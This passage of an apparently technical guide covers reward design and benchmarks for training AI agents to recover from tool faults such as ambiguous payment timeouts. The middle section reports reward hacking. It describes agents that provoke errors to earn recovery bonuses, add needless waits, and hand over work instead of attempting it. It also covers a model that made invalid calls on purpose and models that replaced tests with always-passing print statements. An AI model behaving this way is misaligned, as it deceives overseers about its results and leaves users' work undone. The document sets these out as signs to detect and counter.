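Suppose the attempts in a group share the same hidden outcome, and half resend without a key while half hand over. If the write never ran, the rewards are 1 for resending and 0.4 for handing over. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the write took effect, the rewards are −19 and 0.4, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The division removes the size of the penalty. Resending has the positive advantage in 95% of the groups, so training reinforces it.

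Drawing the outcome separately for each attempt doesn't solve this when duplicates are rare. With four resends in a group, 81% of groups still contain no duplicate. Three changes would work better:

- Leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that a large penalty keeps its size.
- Make more than half of the ambiguous timeouts in training ones that took effect or will do so.
- Replay each decision under every possible outcome, as RetryBench does, and use the weighted average as the reward. Each unkeyed resend then earns 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0, less than a handover.

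Replays suit short tasks, because in a long one the agent would have to continue separately from each outcome.

Training can also discourage good recoveries. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that when the only reward comes at the end, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent retries a search correctly but then adds up the results wrongly, training discourages the retry as well as the arithmetic. The paper found higher retry rates in incorrect attempts across the models it studied, so this could affect many retries. Using short tasks in which the recovery decides the result would reduce the problem, as would starting several attempts from the moment of the fault, much as ReTerm does.

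### Pricing calls and waits

Without a penalty for calls, an agent could look up the same charge 30 times. Suppose each extra call reduces the reward by 0.01, and so does each minute. On the service described earlier, where a single lookup after three minutes is conclusive, a careful recovery takes two or three calls and earns a reward of 0.94 or 0.95.

With a penalty of 0.25 per minute, the same careful recovery would earn about 0.22, so the agent would learn to hand over instead. The penalty should therefore reflect how much a delay harms the user, and should differ between a delayed refund and a delayed emergency page.

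Simulated time makes it practical to teach these behaviors. In Li's benchmark, the agent calls a wait tool that moves a virtual clock forward, so an hour's wait takes almost no real time. In real time, 10,000 training attempts with a three-minute wait each would add 500 hours of waiting.

The clock has to control everything that depends on time, including lookup delays, rate limits, key expiry and a human operator's reply. RetryBench's simulated service has no clock, so it can't test what an agent does with an expired key. Ordinary calls also have to advance the clock, or the agent will learn that constant checking takes no time. The real harness needs a wait tool that works like the one in training, or the agent will have learned to use a tool it doesn't have.

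### How agents game rewards for recovery

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It distinguishes flawed rewards, which a developer has to rewrite, from environments with loopholes, which need bug fixes or stricter limits, though the two overlap.

Small bonuses for particular recovery steps are an obvious target for reward hacking. The table lists four habits they could teach, each with a sign to look for in the logs and a test that removes the habit's benefit.

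| Habit | Reward that encourages it | Sign in the logs | Counter-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless waits | A bonus for waiting before a retry | Waits in runs without faults, or after permission errors | Run the same task without a fault and expect no waits |
| Provoked errors followed by "recovery" | A bonus for each recovery | More invalid calls in fault-free runs than before training | Remove all injected faults and count the remaining errors |
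| Constant escalation | A handover worth more than the agent's chance of success | Handovers when a safe retry was available | Inject a fault that clears on the second attempt |
| A new key on every attempt | A bonus for including a key | More keys than intended actions | Let the charge succeed, lose the reply and count the charges |

Researchers have seen close variants of the first three. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a small program to choose the next step for a code-writing model. A version rewarded for intermediate steps ran tests in 31% of its steps and chose to stop in 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for a version that took costs into account. Its average attempt grew from 5.2 steps to 14.5, and it solved none of the held-out problems in any of the five training runs. Subtracting a cost for each call gives some protection,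 but a waiting bonus of 0.2 would still outweigh a call cost of 0.01.

According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, its commercial coding model, Composer, learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so making one let the model avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The equivalent in recovery training is to reward recovery only from faults that the environment injected.

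Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Rewarding handovers can cause a similar problem. If an agent completes 20% of difficult tasks, it earns 0.2 on average for trying and 0.4 for handing over, so it may stop trying before it has learned how to recover. A developer can start with tasks the agent usually completes, or give the full 0.4 only when the agent had no safe way to continue, given the evidence available to it. The second rule should not depend on whether the write had actually run, which the agent couldn't see, or it would penalize sensible caution whenever the write hadn't.

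The fourth habit is only a prediction. A bonus for reusing one key could also fail in the opposite way, because an agent might send the same key with every charge and so block a second intended payment. The counter-test therefore needs a second test alongside it, in which two identical charges are both correct.

Temporary repairs are another risk. In some *Incident-Arena* cases, an agent deliberately restored a service for the moment instead of fixing the cause. Advancing the simulated clock by a few hours before the final check would expose many of these repairs. In the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 marks questionable behavior, which mostly had no effect on the result, and a score of at least 0.85 marks a strategy meant to pass the checks without the intended repair. The benchmark separately counts the strategies that also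 earned the reward, which need attention first because training will reinforce them.

One review of the logs isn't enough. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models were trained on programming tasks where they could also rewrite the tests. During roughly the first ten training steps, they often tried this and mostly failed. They then turned to solving the problems, but from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always passed. A developer who checked only at step 15 might have thought the problem was over. Reward hacking also occurs in large models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 during METR's tests.

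### What existing fault benchmarks cover

A developer could save work by starting from an existing benchmark, but the two best-known candidates leave out ambiguous writes.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, which appeared in January 2026 despite the date on its first page, measures three things together:

R(k, ε, λ)

This is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k runs, when the instructions are reworded to degree ε and faults occur at level λ. The faults fall into three groups:

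- Network faults are brief timeouts and connection resets.
- Rate limits are either soft, which clear after a wait, or hard, as when a provider suspends the account.
- Data faults are partial replies, changed schemas, stale data and empty replies.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, over 1,280 episodes. In the faulty runs, Gupta set the fault rate to 17.5% of tool calls. Each model ran in two designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. Rewording the instructions lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

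ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta takes this as evidence for simpler designs, but a gap of this size could be chance. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes (98.75%) with only timeouts and 75 of 80 (93.75%) with only rate limits. Gupta infers that agents struggle with backoff, but this four-episode difference could also be chance.

The timeout result in ReliabilityBench is weak evidence about whether agents retry safely. When the benchmark injects a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so q = 0 and an immediate resend is always right. It also scores only the final state. One travel task checks whether flight AA-500 is confirmed in Bob's name, so an agent that also booked another flight would pass. An agent trained on this benchmark would learn the blind retry described in the worked example.

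IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* (2026) injects faults at a different point, into the replies that the agent system receives from its language model. It has six types of fault in three classes:

| Class | Faults |
|---|---|
| Crash | Server error, timeout |
| Omission | Empty reply, truncated reply |
| Value | Garbled text, wrong format |

Each of the six faults can affect the model's text or its tool calls. It can happen once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. That makes 48 combinations (6 × 2 × 4). Eight compound scenarios and nine tests of position bring the total to 65.

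The developers tested five agent systems with four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered MapCoder's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by an average of 48.6 percentage points. MapCoder passes work along a fixed pipeline. The other three systems tested on HumanEval lost between 18 and 24 points. Agents usually noticed crashes and retried, but truncated replies did the most damage, and automatic diagnosis identified them only 4.3% of the time.

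*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the AgentChaos project's web page, concludes that architecture determines robustness, on the grounds that the systems rank the same with all four models. But its own figures show that the ranking changes. MapCoder always came last, while EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models.

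AgentChaos is useful for testing how a harness handles bad replies from its model. It doesn't show what an agent does when a payment service times out, and its results cover programming, mathematics and knowledge questions.

It also excludes tasks in which the planned fault never occurred. That makes sense in an evaluation, since those runs contain nothing to recover from. In training, discarding them could repeat Cursor's mistake, because an agent that expected a penalty for a duplicate write could avoid it by never attempting the write.

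### A checklist of paired tests

A single test can't show whether an agent used good judgment or followed a fixed habit that happened to suit that test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) runs five agent systems on the same inputs with and without faults, to test how well people or software can diagnose a failure. Paired runs can also test recovery, and each row below changes one condition.

| Pair | What stays the same | Correct in the first | Correct in the second |
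|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and no fault | Task, data and tools | Recovers or hands over honestly | Finishes with no extra waits, retries or invalid calls |
| Transient and permanent | The first error message | Finishes within the retry limit | Stops at the limit and reports what remains undone |
| Committed and not committed | The timeout, on a tool without keys but with a known delay limit | Waits, finds the charge and doesn't resend it | Waits, finds nothing and resends once |
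| Key and no key | The timeout and its hidden outcome, with no known delay limit | Resends with the original key | Looks, then hands over if the outcome is still unclear |
| One charge and two | Customer and amount | One key and one charge | Two keys and two charges |
| Complete and partial data | The question and the tool's success message | Gives the total | States that data is missing, if the reply contains a sign of it |

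The agent should pass a pair of tests only if it handles both correctly. If each pair has one transient fault and one permanent fault, an agent that always retries can pass half of the individual tests but none of the pairs.

The final tests should use new faults as well as new tasks. If every late charge in training arrives after 90 seconds, the agent could learn to wait two minutes, which would fail under longer delays. A developer can hold back some delay lengths, error messages and services from training, or train on timeouts and test on server errors that hide a completed charge.

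Detecting rare duplicates requires many tests. If an agent creates none in 300 independent tests, its true duplicate rate is probably below about 1% (3/300, at 95% confidence). Variations on a few templates are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence. Repeated runs also matter, because an agent that passes a given pair of tests 95% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 77% of the time.

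AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for when a fallback should start, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. For a trained agent, the paired tests are worth repeating whenever the model, the harness or a tool contract changes. For example, if a payment provider shortens the time its idempotency keys stay valid, a retry that passed the tests last month can charge the customer twice.
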